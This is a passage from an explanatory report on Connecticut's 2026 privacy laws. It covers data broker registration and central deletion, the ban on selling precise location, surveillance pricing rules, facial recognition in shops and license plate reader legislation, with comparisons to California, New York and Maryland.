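From October 1, 2028, each registered broker must check the system at least once every 45 days and delete the data of everyone with a verified request. A resident whose request the department verifies on August 21, 2028, could wait 12 weeks, because no broker has to check before October and a broker that uses its full 45 days may wait until about November 14. Later requests should move faster, with at most 45 days between verification and the next check, although the law sets no deadline for the department to verify requests.

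After deleting a person's data on request, a broker must repeat the deletion at least every 45 days and may not keep, use or disclose new data it acquires about that person. Public Act 26-100 lets the broker retain whatever it needs to comply, such as a phone number on a suppression list. SB 4 did not clearly allow this, and a broker that had erased everything could not have recognized the person in the next file it bought.

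#### What brokers may keep

A broker that receives a central deletion request must delete all the personal data it holds about the person, including data outside the definition of brokered personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed this mismatch, which favors consumers. But personal data excludes publicly available information, so a broker that holds only land records about someone could ignore the request. That person would have to use the separate right to delete public profiles, one company at a time.

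Brokers may also keep and use data where reasonably necessary for any of 15 purposes. Most are ordinary, such as obeying a subpoena or recalling a dangerous product, but two could matter much more. A broker may keep and disclose data to prevent fraud and identity theft, so companies that sell identity checks to banks could continue much as before. It may also keep data for internal research to "develop, improve or repair any product, service or technology", and could say that almost any database helps it to improve its products. It may not use data kept for research outside the permitted purposes, but a resident would have no easy way to find out if it did.

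### Statistics, audits and fines

Starting July 1, 2029, brokers must post yearly statistics on their websites. Each broker must report how many requests it received through the system, how many led it to delete or retain data, and whether it retained data because of a permitted purpose or an exemption. The first reports cover 2028, so they will contain at most three months of activity.

Each broker must have an independent auditor check its compliance by July 1, 2031, and every three years after that. It must keep each report for at least six years and give it to the department within five business days of a request, but does not have to publish it. The state's list of brokers will show only whether a broker has had an audit and when it last submitted a report.

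The original SB 4 allowed a fine of up to $200 a day for each violation. Public Act 26-100 changed this to up to $200 a day *per consumer*. Fox Rothschild's *Connecticut's New Data Broker Law SB 4* (2026) flagged the change because some early summaries gave a flat figure of $500. A broker that sold one resident's data for 90 days without registering could owe up to $18,000, and one that sold 1,000 residents' data for the same period could owe up to $18 million.

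The penalty calculation is less certain for failing to register than for ignoring deletion requests. A broker that ignores 50 deletion requests has plainly wronged 50 people, but failing to register doesn't wrong anyone in particular. The natural reading is that every resident whose data the broker sold while unregistered counts. The commissioner must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty and will probably impose much less than the maximum, as the law allows.

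Fines and registration fees go into an account that pays for the deletion system. If as many brokers register in Connecticut as in California, which has more than 650, the fees will bring in about $1.6 million a year. The commissioner may also charge brokers for access to the system, up to the cost of providing it, and may join a system shared with other states.

### Who is exempt

The exemptions for credit reporting and finance are fairly narrow, applying only "to the extent" that federal credit reporting or financial privacy law regulates a company's activity. A credit bureau's reports to lenders are exempt, but a marketing list that the same bureau sells outside those laws is not.

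The health exemption is much wider because it covers whole organizations. It exempts hospitals, health insurers and their *business associates*, the contractors that handle patient records for them. A large data company that processes records for a single hospital could argue that it is exempt even when it sells marketing lists unrelated to patients.

The exemption for existing customers has a similar problem. It covers a business that collects information about its current or former customers, investors or donors, or about consumers who had a similar relationship with it. A supermarket may therefore sell data from its loyalty program without registering. An app whose users accepted its terms of service can probably do the same, since those terms are a contract.

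A further exemption covers any business that "performs services for" a company in that position or for a government body. It was presumably meant for mailing houses and similar contractors, but read literally it could cover much of the industry. A broker that adds phone numbers to a retailer's customer list is performing a service for the retailer, and one that supplies addresses to the police could argue that it is performing a service for a government body.

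Political committees and driver records handled in compliance with federal law are also exempt. An unregistered broker may still sell access to newspapers and books, directory assistance, and some public information, including facts about a person's business or profession.

How much of the data broker trade the law still covers depends largely on how the commissioner and the courts read the clause about services. If they read it narrowly, the law still covers most of what people usually call data brokering: marketing lists, people-search sites, sales leads and location data from companies with no customer relationship to the people concerned. If they read it literally, the law would cover little except brokers that sell to individuals or to each other. Courts generally avoid readings that would make a law pointless, so the narrow reading seems more likely. The commissioner can settle some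 of these questions by regulation and would do well to start with this one.

### California's two-year head start

Connecticut copied the basic design of California's Delete Act of 2023 and is the second state to combine a data broker registry with a central deletion system. Oregon, Texas and Vermont have registries but no central deletion system.

| | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| When brokers register | By January 31, for activity in the previous year | Before selling any data, from January 1, 2027 |
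| Deletion system opens | January 2026 | By July 1, 2028 |
| Brokers must act on requests | From August 1, 2026 | From October 1, 2028 |
| How often they must check | Every 45 days | Every 45 days |
| First audits | From January 1, 2028 | By July 1, 2031 |
| Fine for not registering | $200 a day | Up to $200 a day per consumer |
| Fine for not deleting | $200 a day per request | Up to $200 a day per consumer |

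California's system is the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), a separate state agency first checks that the person lives in California and shares only the result with DROP. The person then enters her name, phone number and email address, and can add identifiers for her phone or car.

DROP turns these details into scrambled codes by *hashing*, which always produces the same code from the same input. Brokers hash their own records in the same way and look for matches. If a broker already holds the phone number, it finds the matching code and deletes the record. Otherwise, it sees only a meaningless string. The method would suit Connecticut, where the law restricts the personal data that brokers can see through the system. However, a broker with an old phone number or a misspelled name may find no match.

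Sign-ups for California's DROP platform have grown steadily. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026) reported the early total, and CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 sign-ups and 581 registered brokers on June 2. By the beginning of October, more than 550,000 people had signed up and more than 650 brokers were registered.

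That is only about 1.6 percent of the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet. A similar rate in Connecticut would mean fewer than 60,000 people.

The early results are encouraging. CalPrivacy reported in October that 99 percent of the people who signed up had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 percent by 100 or more. The second figure is much more informative, since deletion by one broker out of 650 would change very little. Both figures rely on brokers' own reports, and California's audits have not begun.

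Before DROP, most California brokers received few requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. The main exception was Cuebiq, a location data company that reported 26 million deletion requests in 2024, but it said this number included advertising opt-outs and requests forwarded by its partners. Connecticut's statistics should be easier to compare because they include only requests made through the state system.

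#### Finding the brokers that don't register

A deletion system reaches only the brokers that register, so California has directed much of its effort at those that didn't. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* describes a special enforcement team that CalPrivacy created in November 2025. The Clearinghouse, which co-sponsored the Delete Act, lists fines of $56,600 for ROR Partners, $55,400 for Accurate Append and about $35,000 each for Growbots and UpLead. Background Alert agreed to stop operating through 2028.

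Enforcement has since sped up. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists Delete Act orders involving six companies between June 24 and August 27, 2026. The last was against SalesIntel, a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late (Law360, *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). That equals 182 days at $200 a day. According to CalPrivacy's *Stipulated Final Order* (2026), SalesIntel offered more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers.

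These fines are small for companies of that size. Connecticut's per-consumer penalty could be a much stronger deterrent, but a company like SalesIntel might not have to register there. The CTDPA's definition of a consumer, which SB 4 also uses for brokers, excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. SalesIntel could argue that it sells the details of sales managers and purchasing directors, not consumers. The state could answer that a personal mobile number also reaches its owner outside work, and that the owner never dealt with SalesIntel in any capacity. The state seems to have the better argument, but the question is unsettled.

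### The ban on selling precise location

Connecticut's ban on selling precise location data took effect on October 1, 2026. Sections 14 and 15 of SB 4 amend the CTDPA to bar controllers and third parties from selling data that place a consumer within a radius of 1,750 feet, about a third of a mile. The only stated exceptions are for the content of communications and data from utility meters.

Before October, a company could sell precise location data if the consumer consented. The new ban has no exception for consent, which matters because people often give an app access to their location without thinking about who else will get it. An app may still collect the location with consent and use it, for instance to show a local forecast.

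#### What counts as a sale

A *sale* under the CTDPA is an exchange of personal data for money or anything else of value. Proskauer warns app makers to look closely at software development kits, the ready-made code that other companies supply for apps. If a supplier provides its code for free in return for users' coordinates, which it receives for its own purposes, the app maker may be selling those coordinates.

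Proskauer also describes the act as restricting the "sharing" and "transfer" of location data, but the enacted text bans only selling. The ban doesn't cover a company that shares the data and gets nothing in return, though few companies do this and it would still require consent. The definition of a sale has further exceptions.

| What the company does | Is it a banned sale? |
|---|---|
| A weather app gives coordinates to an advertising network for a share of revenue | Yes |
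| A location broker resells coordinates that it bought from apps | Yes |
| A taxi app sends a passenger's location to the driver | No, because the passenger requested the service |
| A retailer stores coordinates with a cloud company that works on its instructions | No, because the cloud company is a processor |
| An app passes coordinates to another company in the same corporate group | No, because the recipient is an affiliate |
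| A company transfers its location records to the buyer of its business | No, because transfers of assets are exempt |

Another exception covers disclosures that the consumer "directs" the company to make, and companies may try to use it to keep selling location data with consent. An app could add a button labeled "share my location with our partners" and claim that anyone who pressed it had directed the disclosure. If that argument succeeded, the ban would be little stronger than the old consent rule. A court should distinguish a person who sends her location to a friend or a delivery driver from one who merely accepts an app maker's plan to sell it, but the text doesn't draw that line clearly.

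The ban also doesn't cover less precise data. A company may sell the fact that someone was in New Haven. It may also sell a report that 4,000 phones visited a shopping mall last week, if nobody can reasonably trace the report to individuals. It can probably sell conclusions drawn from location too, such as a list of people who often go to the gym, because the list doesn't give anyone's location. If the conclusion concerns religion or health, the company needs consent, because those are themselves sensitive data.

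#### Whose phones the ban protects

The ban covers Connecticut residents wherever they go, such as a Hartford resident on vacation in Florida, but it doesn't cover visitors to the state. This is difficult for brokers because their files often identify phones by advertising ID instead of by name. To exclude Connecticut residents, a broker might have to work out where each phone is kept overnight, which is the kind of analysis that worries people about location data. It is simpler to drop every phone that appears regularly in the state.

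The ban binds small companies as well as large ones, because precise location is sensitive data, but the CTDPA's usual exemptions apply.

The Attorney General enforces the CTDPA, but the commissioner of consumer protection may also act against a broker that sells precise location. Section 3 of SB 4 forbids brokers to sell personal data in violation of the CTDPA, and violations of section 3 carry a fine of up to $200 a day per consumer. For a broker with data on tens of thousands of phones, this fine may well be a greater risk than enforcement by the Attorney General.

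Oregon also banned the sale of precise location data in 2025, as did Virginia in 2026. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, has published a model bill for other states. Maryland went further in 2024 by banning the sale of sensitive data altogether. In Connecticut, a company can still sell a person's health or biometric data with that person's consent.

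## Prices set with a shopper's personal data

A company that is barred from selling a shopper's location can still use it to decide what to charge her. Critics call the use of personal data to set customized prices *surveillance pricing*. Starting July 1, 2027, Connecticut will require companies that raise an online price in this way to tell the customer, and will ban retailers and food delivery services from doing it at all.

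Connecticut's rules on prices set with a shopper's personal data were originally in section 11 of SB 4 and were due to start on October 1, 2026. The legislature repealed that section before it took effect and then replaced it twice. The current version is section 11 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Various Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Proposals* (2026). That act, House Bill 5563 or Public Act 26-130, also covers shoplifting, heliports and prison health care. EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) reports that Governor Lamont signed it on June 4.

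| Version | Whom the ban covers | Start date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 4, sec. 11 | Retailers, in stores and online, and food delivery services | October 1, 2026 | Repealed |
| House Bill 5222, sec. 44 | Retailers' in-person sales, and food delivery services | February 1, 2027 | Repealed |
| House Bill 5563, sec. 11 | Retailers, in stores and online, and food delivery services | July 1, 2027 | Current law |

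Several published start dates for the limits on surveillance pricing are wrong or incomplete. In September the Connecticut Attorney General listed them among the rights beginning October 1, 2026, about three months after the repeal. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing before Lamont signed the final bill, gave February 1, 2027. Chain Store Age's *Connecticut governor signs bill to regulate surveillance pricing* gave July 1 without a year, so readers could have expected the law to take effect within weeks.

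### What counts as surveillance pricing

Under House Bill 5563, a company engages in surveillance pricing if it sets a customized price for a consumer or group of consumers based at least partly on personal data that it gathered through technology or acquired from someone else. The technology could be a camera, a sensor or software that tracks a phone. The law covers goods and services for personal, family or household use and uses the CTDPA's definition of a consumer.

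SB 4's ban covered only prices "specific to a consumer", so a store could have argued that it had set its price for a group of 500 similar shoppers. Extending the ban to groups of consumers removed that defense.

SB 4 also limited the disclosure rule to prices set with a *price setting device*, meaning software or another automatic process that calculates a price from a consumer's personal data. House Bill 5563 dropped the term, so the rule now also applies when an employee looks at a customer's browsing history and picks a higher price by hand.

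Both rules restrict discounts much less than price increases. A *discounted price* is verifiably lower than the *bona fide market price*, which is the price that a retailer or food delivery service regularly advertises to the public "for a reasonably substantial period of time". The law doesn't specify how long that is or require that anyone pay the advertised price.

### The notice on online prices

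From July 2027, anyone doing business in Connecticut who uses surveillance pricing and shows the resulting price online must display this notice or a similar one: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The average consumer must be able to see the notice easily. A company doesn't need to display it for a discounted price or for its regular market price. SB 4 would have required the words "BY A PRICE SETTING DEVICE" after "INCREASED".

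A company that must display the notice must also tell customers about their CTDPA rights, such as the right to see or delete their data. The notice rule has no minimum business size, so a small guesthouse that the CTDPA doesn't cover could have to describe rights that its guests can't use against it.

The definition of a market price causes a bigger problem because it mentions only retailers and food delivery services, while the notice rule also applies to hotels, gyms and ticket sellers. Under a literal reading, a hotel has no market price and therefore cannot offer a discounted one. If it used a guest's data to take 10 percent off a room, it would have to announce that it had increased the price. A court would probably avoid this result by applying the same test to the hotel's regular rate.

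Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law* (2026) describes the notice as a duty for companies other than retailers and delivery services, but the enacted text applies it to "any person". A retailer that secretly raises a customer's price online therefore breaks both rules, and displaying the notice would not make the price legal.

### The ban and its exceptions

The ban covers *retail sellers*, meaning retailers to the extent that they sell tangible goods, including food. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that tangible goods include digital ones. The law's text doesn't support Proskauer's reading that the ban also covers businesses that sell services. A hairdresser who charges one client more because of her data only has to disclose it, and only if the price appears online. The ban also covers *third-party delivery services*, which are outside companies that handle delivery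 or online orders for places that sell food.

These companies may still use personal data for:

- discounts to attract, keep or win back a customer, or to sell her something else
- price differences that reflect justifiable differences in cost, such as a longer delivery, or in timing, including changes in supply and demand
- discounts that are open to anyone who meets published terms, to a broad group such as veterans or students, or to members of a loyalty program that they chose to join
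- correcting a pricing error or resetting a price after an outage

The exception for attracting and keeping customers became much broader between versions. In SB 4, it covered only discounts on services meant to retain existing customers. A phone company could have made a special offer to a customer about to leave, but a shoe store could not have.

Retailers must post the terms of group and loyalty discounts on their websites. The enacted text requires posting only in the paragraph on published terms, groups and loyalty programs, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a condition of every exception. A retailer apparently does not have to post a personal offer to win back a lapsed customer. Consumer Reports seems to read the law the same way, since it wants the legislature to make discount exemptions depend on public disclosure.

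Insurers are exempt from both rules. SB 4 also exempted banks and many other financial firms, but House Bill 5563 replaced that exemption with a narrower one for companies that can show they base credit decisions and the price of financial services on credit reports or on factors that federal lending law permits. A bank that raised a fee because of a customer's browsing history would no longer be exempt just because it is a bank.

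The new exemption has its own flaw, because it exempts the "person" and not just the credit decision. A department store that uses credit reports to set the interest rate on its store card could claim that it may also personalize the price of its coats. A court should reject this argument, because it would exempt many of the largest retailers from the ban, but better drafting would have prevented it.

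### Four prices under the law

#### A supermarket loyalty coupon

Ellen Novak's supermarket sees from her loyalty card that she buys cat food every month, and it sends her a coupon for $2 off a $12 bag. The coupon gives her a customized price based on personal data, but the supermarket can still send it. If Novak chose to join the loyalty program, the loyalty exception applies as long as the supermarket posts the discount and its terms. If the supermarket enrolled her automatically, it can instead say that the coupon is meant to keep her as a customer.

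#### A higher delivery fee based on browsing history

A food delivery app detects that a user hasn't looked at any competing apps and charges him $6.99 for a delivery that costs his neighbor $4.99. The ban applies if $4.99 is the regular fee and both orders travel the same distance at the same time. It might not apply if the app regularly advertises $6.99 and calls the neighbor's fee a discount.

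An app that delivers clothes or furniture for other stores isn't a third-party delivery service under this law, because it doesn't serve places that sell food. Unless it sells the goods itself, it could charge the higher fee and display the notice.

#### An airline fare

A flight is not a tangible good, so the ban doesn't cover airlines. A fare that rises as the plane fills needs no notice, because the airline isn't using anyone's personal data to set it. If the airline charges a traveler more because she has searched for the same flight three times, the notice rule as written applies.

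Federal law probably blocks even the notice requirement for airlines. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to airline prices, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court applied it to state rules on fare advertisements. Connecticut travelers are therefore unlikely to see the notice on airline websites, though hotels have no comparable federal protection.

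#### A price that rises at peak time

A pizza chain would be engaging in surveillance pricing if it charged $2 more only to people whose past orders showed that they always buy pizza on Fridays. Charging everyone $2 more on Friday evenings doesn't count, because the chain doesn't need to know anything about the customer to do it.

Ride-hailing is harder to classify because the fare depends partly on where the passenger's phone is. The ban doesn't cover rides, but the notice rule might. The exceptions for cost and timing are in the same subsection as the ban, so a ride company can't be sure that they also apply to the notice rule. They probably do, because prices that fall under the exceptions don't count as surveillance pricing, and the notice rule covers only surveillance pricing.

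### Evidence that companies do this

There is good evidence that companies have the tools and data to personalize prices, but much less evidence of how often they use them to charge someone more.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, studied the companies that supply the tools. In July 2024 it ordered eight of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, to provide information about their pricing products. Its staff published early findings in January 2025. The suppliers had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing retailers, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements.

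That study showed what the tools could do with personal data, but it didn't measure how many shoppers paid more. The staff used hypothetical examples to protect business secrets. In one, a store identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results. Connecticut's law wouldn't cover this, because the store changes the order of the products, not their prices.

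In December 2025 Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published an investigation of actual prices on Instacart, the grocery delivery company. Nearly 400 people shopped for the same basket at the same time. They found different prices for the same products from the same store, with gaps of up to 23 percent on some items. Consumer Reports estimated that such differences could cost a family more than $1,200 a year, presumably assuming the family keeps getting the higher prices.

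The Instacart tests proved that customers paid different prices, but not that personal data determined who paid more. Instacart said it assigned prices at random, which would produce the same pattern. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to compare shoppers with deliberately different profiles. Instacart soon ended the program, but it told Consumer Reports that stores and food brands could still test promotions and discounts on its platform.

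If Instacart's explanation is right, the best-known recent case of unequal grocery prices might have been legal in Connecticut even under the ban. The state could argue that a company uses personal data when it relies on a customer's account to keep her in the same test group. That argument seems weak, because her price would still depend on chance and not on anything the company knew about her.

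Consumer Reports also investigated the supermarket chain Kroger and found that it kept detailed profiles of individual shoppers, including guesses about their income, education and family size. One customer who asked for her data received 62 pages, but this doesn't prove that Kroger used the data to set her prices.

### New York, Maryland and other states

New York was the first state to require disclosure. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Unlike Connecticut's rule, it generally applies to discounts as well as price increases. It also explicitly excludes location data that a ride-hailing company uses only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

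The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued over the New York law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by forcing stores to publish a misleading warning. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the case in October 2025. The judge considered the notice factual, and courts usually give states more room to require factual statements in advertising than to restrict speech. The law took effect in November 2025.

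That decision helps Connecticut but doesn't bind its courts. Connecticut and New York are both in the Second Circuit, so a ruling by that appeals court on New York's law would bind federal judges in Connecticut too. Connecticut's exemption for discounts removes one of the retailers' better arguments. But Connecticut's wording, "increased", is a stronger claim than New York's "set by an algorithm", and a company with no regular price could object that the state was making it publish something false.

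Maryland was the first state to ban surveillance pricing. Governor Wes Moore signed its Protection From Predatory Pricing Act in April 2026, and it takes effect on October 1. The act covers only food sellers and the services that deliver for them, whereas Connecticut's ban also covers goods such as shoes and televisions. EPIC, which supports such bans, considers Connecticut's law better than Maryland's in both scope and enforcement.

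New York's legislature also passed a ban, the One Fair Price Act, on June 5, 2026, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. Proskauer describes it as similar to Connecticut's, with exceptions for typical discount programs. California and New Jersey have also considered bans. ICSC, a trade group for shopping centers, expects lawmakers to take up the subject again in 2027 (*Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions*, 2026).

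### Do these rules discourage discounts?

Retailers object that they mostly use personal data to offer discounts, and that legal risk will make them offer fewer. This could hurt people on low incomes, because a store that can identify its most price-conscious customers may charge them less than it would if it had to charge everyone the same price.

The objection has some force, because Proskauer advises companies to involve lawyers before they launch or significantly change a personalized pricing program, and legal fees will burden a small grocer more than a national chain. But Connecticut's law still allows most discounts, and sellers can use personal data for every kind it allows. It is also uncertain whether personalized pricing benefits poorer shoppers. Software that estimates how much someone will pay may well set a higher price for a person without a car, who cannot easily shop elsewhere.

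Consumer Reports has the opposite concern, that businesses will raise their list prices and then give personal discounts based on what each customer seems willing to pay. Suppose a store's software predicts that Novak would pay $9.50 for a jar of coffee and her neighbor only $7. If the regular price is $8, the store can't legally charge Novak $9.50. But it could raise the regular price to $10, advertise that price for long enough, and then offer Novak 50 cents off and her neighbor $3 off. Both would then pay what the software predicted, apparently without the store breaking the law.

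Competition limits this tactic, since a store that advertises coffee at $10 will lose shoppers who compare prices before they leave home. The Attorney General, who alone enforces both rules, could also argue that a price almost nobody pays isn't a bona fide one. That argument would be hard to win because the definition depends on what the store advertises, not what customers pay.

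## Facial recognition in shops and automated license plate readers

Shops mostly use cameras to catch thieves, and some now use them to recognize faces. In January 2026 News 12, a local television channel, reported that a ShopRite supermarket in Norwalk used facial recognition and had a sign about it next to the entrance. ShopRite's parent company said biometrics helped stores identify repeat offenders and organized theft. Stop & Shop and Stew Leonard's told the channel they didn't use facial recognition.

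Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required such signs and limited which databases a shop may search. The rule was originally in section 16 of SB 4, but House Bill 5222 repealed that section before it took effect. The rule is now in section 45 of Public Act 26-100. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research calls the two versions "substantially similar", apart from a new exception for shoppers who consent.

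### Scanning faces without consent

Biometric data are sensitive data under the CTDPA, so a business normally needs consent to process them. The Connecticut General Assembly's text of SB 4 excludes photographs and video from the definition but includes any data that software generates from them to identify a specific person. A shop therefore doesn't need consent to record shoppers with an ordinary security camera, but it normally does to use software that measures their faces to identify them.

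The CTDPA also has a security exemption, so it doesn't restrict a business's ability to prevent or detect theft, fraud, harassment or any other illegal activity. A shop can therefore argue that it may scan every visitor without asking for consent, because most shoplifters would refuse.

The new rule attaches two conditions to this use of facial recognition:

- The business may match faces only against a database that it alone maintains.
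- It must post a clearly legible sign at each entrance, with a link or QR code to its facial recognition policy.

The policy must give contact information for the Attorney General's office. It may also explain how the shop's guards deal with customers.

A business does not need a sign at an entrance to an area that only authorized employees may enter. Workers who use that entrance may never see a notice, and the CTDPA gives them little protection because it does not treat people acting in an employment context as consumers. A loading dock that also admits outside delivery drivers probably needs a sign.

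Connecticut's Attorney General had already tried to narrow the security exemption. The *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) described a violation notice that the Attorney General's office had sent to a Connecticut supermarket over its use of biometric software against shoplifting. In the report, the office told retailers that the exemption was "not a blanket exception" and that sensitive data require consent. It also told them to limit what they collect, set deletion policies, assess the risks in writing and count their false matches.

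That guidance is informal and not binding. The new rule makes it harder to argue that a shop needs consent to look for thieves, because a warning sign would add little if every shopper had to agree first. The guidance on data collection, deletion and security is still useful because the CTDPA's general limits apply even to exempt processing.

The drafters put the new conditions in the same section as the exemption. That section begins by providing that nothing in the CTDPA, apparently including the section itself, restricts a business's ability to prevent crime. A retailer could therefore argue that the sign requirement has no force. A court would almost certainly reject this argument because it would make the whole rule pointless.

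The consent exception has a similar problem. A shop need not meet the conditions "with respect to a consumer" who has agreed to facial recognition in the course of a commercial transaction. Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) treats this as excluding commercial uses the customer consents to, such as paying by face at the checkout. Read literally, though, the exception would also remove that customer's protection against shared watchlists. The better reading is that her consent covers only the payment, because the CTDPA requires consent to be specific.

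### Shared watchlists and other databases

The limit on databases matters most for shops that want to pool their lists of suspected thieves. Without it, a person accused by one chain could be treated as a suspect at every store in the network.

| What a shop does | Does the law allow it? |
|---|---|
| Matches faces against photos of people its own guards caught stealing | Yes, with signs |
| Matches faces against a watchlist that several chains maintain together | No |
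| Searches a police database for a visitor's face | No |
| Adds a photo from another chain to its own database | Apparently yes |
| Recognizes regular customers and sends them offers | Only with consent, because this is not a security use |
| Records video without identifying anyone | Yes, without the facial recognition sign |

The fourth row shows a serious gap. The Connecticut law controls who maintains the database but not where the pictures come from. Two chains could email each other photos of suspects every morning, and each could add them to its own list. This would be slower than a shared system, and each chain would have to maintain its own list, but an innocent person could still end up on both.

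Many shops buy facial recognition from an outside supplier that stores the data. EPIC says the rule requires a company to maintain the database itself, which could rule out this arrangement. The state will probably accept a supplier that keeps each shop's list separate and follows the shop's instructions, since the CTDPA treats such a supplier as a processor. A supplier that combined its customers' lists would break the rule.

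The legislature also didn't set a minimum accuracy for facial recognition or limit how long a shop may keep scans of people's faces. It didn't specify who may go on a list, so a shop could add someone a guard merely suspected.

It also did not create an appeal for someone the software wrongly identifies. She could use the CTDPA's ordinary right to have her data deleted, but the shop would probably cite the security exemption. She could answer that keeping an innocent person's facial data doesn't prevent crime. If the shop still refused, she could complain to the Attorney General.

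Small shops must follow the rule too, but the CTDPA's usual exemptions apply. A nonprofit museum, for example, could scan visitors' faces without posting a sign and search any database for matches.

The law defines facial recognition independently of biometric data, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. A supplier therefore can't avoid the sign requirement by claiming that its software produces no biometric data. The requirement covers only technology that identifies a specific person, so it doesn't apply to cameras that just count visitors or estimate their ages.

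### How often the software is wrong

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and turns it into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares this template with that of each person in a database and calculates a similarity score. If the score exceeds a chosen *threshold*, the software alerts the staff.

A *false match* occurs when the software alerts staff to someone who only resembles a person in the database. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real shoplifters, so the shop or its supplier has to decide which mistake is worse.

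The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests facial recognition software. In tests on a database of 1.6 million people, it sets the match threshold so that 0.3 percent of searches for people who are not in the database produce a false match. At that threshold, the best algorithms miss well under 1 percent of the people who are in the database when the images are clear mugshots.

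A supermarket with 3,000 visitors a day and the same false match rate would get about nine false alerts a day, or more than 3,000 a year. If three real shoplifters also came in one day and the software recognized them all, nine of that day's 12 alerts would be wrong. Even a low false match rate can mean that most alerts point to innocent people, because so few visitors are on the list.

A supermarket's database would be much smaller than NIST's, however. Each person added to a database is another chance for a coincidental resemblance, so with many algorithms false matches rise roughly in proportion to the database's size. A supermarket with 1,600 people on its list and the same threshold would get only about one false alert every 111 days.

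Real shops may do much worse than that. Security cameras often film people from above while they are moving or wearing hats, and a shop may lower the threshold to catch more thieves. Error rates also vary by race. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing pairs of photos, although some did far better. The Attorney General's advice to count false matches and check whom they affect is therefore sensible, and it's a pity the legislature didn't make it binding.

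#### Rite Aid

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had added tens of thousands of people to its database, often using poor-quality images, and that the software had produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, more than 130 stores received over 900 alerts for the same photo. Staff followed customers, accused them of theft or called the police, and in one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

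The agency also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

Connecticut's rule would have prevented little of this. Rite Aid, which the agency said had not told customers about the scans, would have had to put up signs. But the chain was matching faces against its own list, which Connecticut allows. Its main failures were bad photos, inadequate testing and poorly trained staff, and the new rule covers none of them. The federal settlement went further. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must test it, tell people when it adds them to the database and answer complaints in writing.

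#### A false accusation in Manchester

A correct match can also harm an innocent person if the database is wrong. In May and June 2025, two Home Bargains stores in Greater Manchester, England, made a customer, Danielle Horan, leave. She eventually learned that the retailer had reported her to Facewatch, a facial recognition company, for stealing about £10 worth of toilet paper that she had paid for.

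Facewatch runs a watchlist service for many retailers. A Connecticut shop couldn't match faces against a list it shared with other companies, but a chain could still list a customer by mistake in its own database and turn her away from all its branches. She would need a way to find out that she was on the list and have the entry removed, because more accurate software would still match her to it.

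### The right that legislators dropped

According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), an earlier version of SB 4, which the General Law Committee approved on March 16, required a shop's policy to include a way for people to find out whether they were in the shop's database and to request removal.

Tim Phelan of the Connecticut Retail Network, a trade group, objected, telling the committee that shops should still be able to use facial recognition for safety and to prevent theft. He argued that people should not be able to request deletion in those situations and that shops should be able to share data with the police. The Connecticut Food Association, which represents grocers, supported the bill's general aims but asked for technical changes to this part.

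The retailers reasonably objected that real thieves would be the first to ask for removal. But the committee's version only required a way to make a request, and legislators could have let shops refuse when they had evidence of theft. They dropped both provisions instead. The enacted rule followed the Connecticut General Assembly's *LCO No. 4531* (2026), an amendment by Maroney, Duff and others that replaced the bill's whole text.

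Civil liberties advocates generally supported the bill. The Connecticut branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called it a meaningful step, and Senate Democrats said it would make facial recognition more transparent. A sign gives shoppers some choice, at least where another supermarket is nearby.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Requiring Certain Retail Business Establishments to Display Signs* (2016) would have required shops, from July 2016, to post a notice if they captured and stored visitors' biometric identifiers. Ten years later, the legislature's main addition to the sign requirement was the limit on shared databases.

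### The license plate rules are in another act

The enacted SB 4 does not restrict automated license plate readers, although Biometric Update and StateScoop both reported that it does. Section 18 of the committee's version would have barred the companies that run these systems from selling or sharing the data.

The rules on license plate readers are in sections 13 to 15 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Democracy and Government Accountability* (2026), also called Senate Bill 397 or Public Act 26-14. The ACLU of Connecticut's *S.B. 397* explains that legislators merged the contents of a separate plate reader bill, House Bill 5449, into the larger act. Governor Lamont signed the act on May 4, 2026, according to Flock Safety's *What Does Connecticut SB397 Mean for ALPR Use Across the State* (2026).

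A plate reader photographs passing cars and converts each plate into text, which police can search along with the time, place and details of the vehicle. A single record shows only where a car was at one moment, but thousands of them can show where its driver works, worships and sees a doctor.

The act doesn't cover speed cameras, red light cameras or cameras that catch drivers passing school buses. The state transportation department had asked for an exemption for its speed cameras when it commented on SB 4.

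### The dispute over Flock cameras

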